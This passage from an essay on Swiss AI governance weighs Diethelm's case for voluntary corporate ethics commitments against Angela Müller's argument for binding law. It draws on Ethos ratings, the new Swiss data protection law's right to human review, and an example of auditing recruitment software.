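This is probably her best point, as recruitment shows. A customer who gets a wrong answer may complain, but a rejected applicant just goes away, and the company never learns of its mistake. Suppose software rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants, including 30 who were well qualified. This would not show up in the company's ordinary figures. If recruiters read 100 of the rejected applications, chosen at random, they should find about three good ones, and the chance of finding none is about three per cent. The check takes perhaps a day or two. Diethelm does not propose this test, but it is the sort of work that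 a company can skip while its guideline still looks complete.

### Voluntary commitments or law

Diethelm told Surber that voluntary obligations work faster than law, and often more efficiently, but that ethics washing leads to regulation. On this view, companies first get the chance to regulate themselves, and legislation follows if they don't do so seriously.

She is clearly right that a single company can act faster than lawmakers. A board can adopt rules on AI at its next meeting, while the reform of Swiss data protection law took six years from the government's proposal to its entry into force. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act when ChatGPT appeared, and had to add rules for general-purpose models to a draft from 2021.

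The advantage is doubtful for a whole economy. If the average in Ethos' ratings keeps rising by about six points a year, as it did between 2021 and 2023, it will take more than ten years to reach the score that Swisscom, the top-rated company, already had. This projection is crude, and some of the rise may be due to companies preparing for the new data protection law, but it suggests that only a few willing companies move quickly.

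How well voluntary rules work depends largely on who loses from bad behaviour. Wrong answers drive customers away, so a company has its own reason to prevent them. But individual pricing earns money, and a shop that gives it up may lose business to a competitor that keeps it. Voluntary promises are weakest in such cases, and a rule that binds every shop removes the disadvantage.

A law can also give rights to the person affected. Under the new Swiss data protection law, people can, with some exceptions, ask for a human to review an important decision that software alone has made about them. A rejected applicant can hardly enforce a company's ethical guideline, but she can use this right even against a company with no interest in ethics.

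On the day Ethos elected Diethelm, it held a panel discussion on the Responsible Business Initiative, a proposal to make Swiss companies liable for human rights abuses and environmental damage abroad. In 2020 a narrow majority of Swiss voters accepted the proposal, but it failed because most cantons rejected it. A milder law took its place, mainly requiring companies to report and to check their supply chains. It is not known how Diethelm voted or what she thought of the proposal.

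Angela Müller, who heads AlgorithmWatch CH, the Swiss branch of the campaign group, argues for binding rules on AI. In June 2026 Heimann interviewed her for the news site Watson in *«KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt»*. Her main concern is the power of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Authorities, schools, the media and companies can hardly avoid their search engines, social media, AI tools and cloud services. She thinks this gives the four companies a unique combination of economic, public and political power, including power over opinion.

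Müller wants democratic legislation to set conditions that AI companies must meet before their products reach the market, and other conditions for those who use AI. She doesn't expect regulation to be enough, and also calls for support for journalism and people's understanding of democracy, and for more public research so that publicly funded AI can compete with the large companies' products.

Diethelm and Müller were addressing different questions, and Diethelm made her remark six years earlier, before ChatGPT. She was talking about how a company can adopt an ethical approach, whereas Müller was asked how to break a concentration of power. Voluntary commitments by users of AI do very little about that concentration, because a Swiss insurer can write an excellent guideline and still depend on a model whose maker sets the terms. Müller's case for law is therefore stronger where the makers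 of AI are concerned. Diethelm's approach is more useful inside the insurer, because no law can specify every bad use in advance and somebody has to decide whether a particular use is a good idea.

Despite their differences, Müller and Diethelm share some views. Müller says AI does not have to come from the big technology companies, and Diethelm insists that people decide what technology is for. In their white paper, she and Sennhauser also called for the state to do more.

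Diethelm's business interests do not all favor the same approach to regulation. Companies that want voluntary guidelines may hire her as an ethics consultant, and stricter data protection law brings work to Datenschutzpartner.
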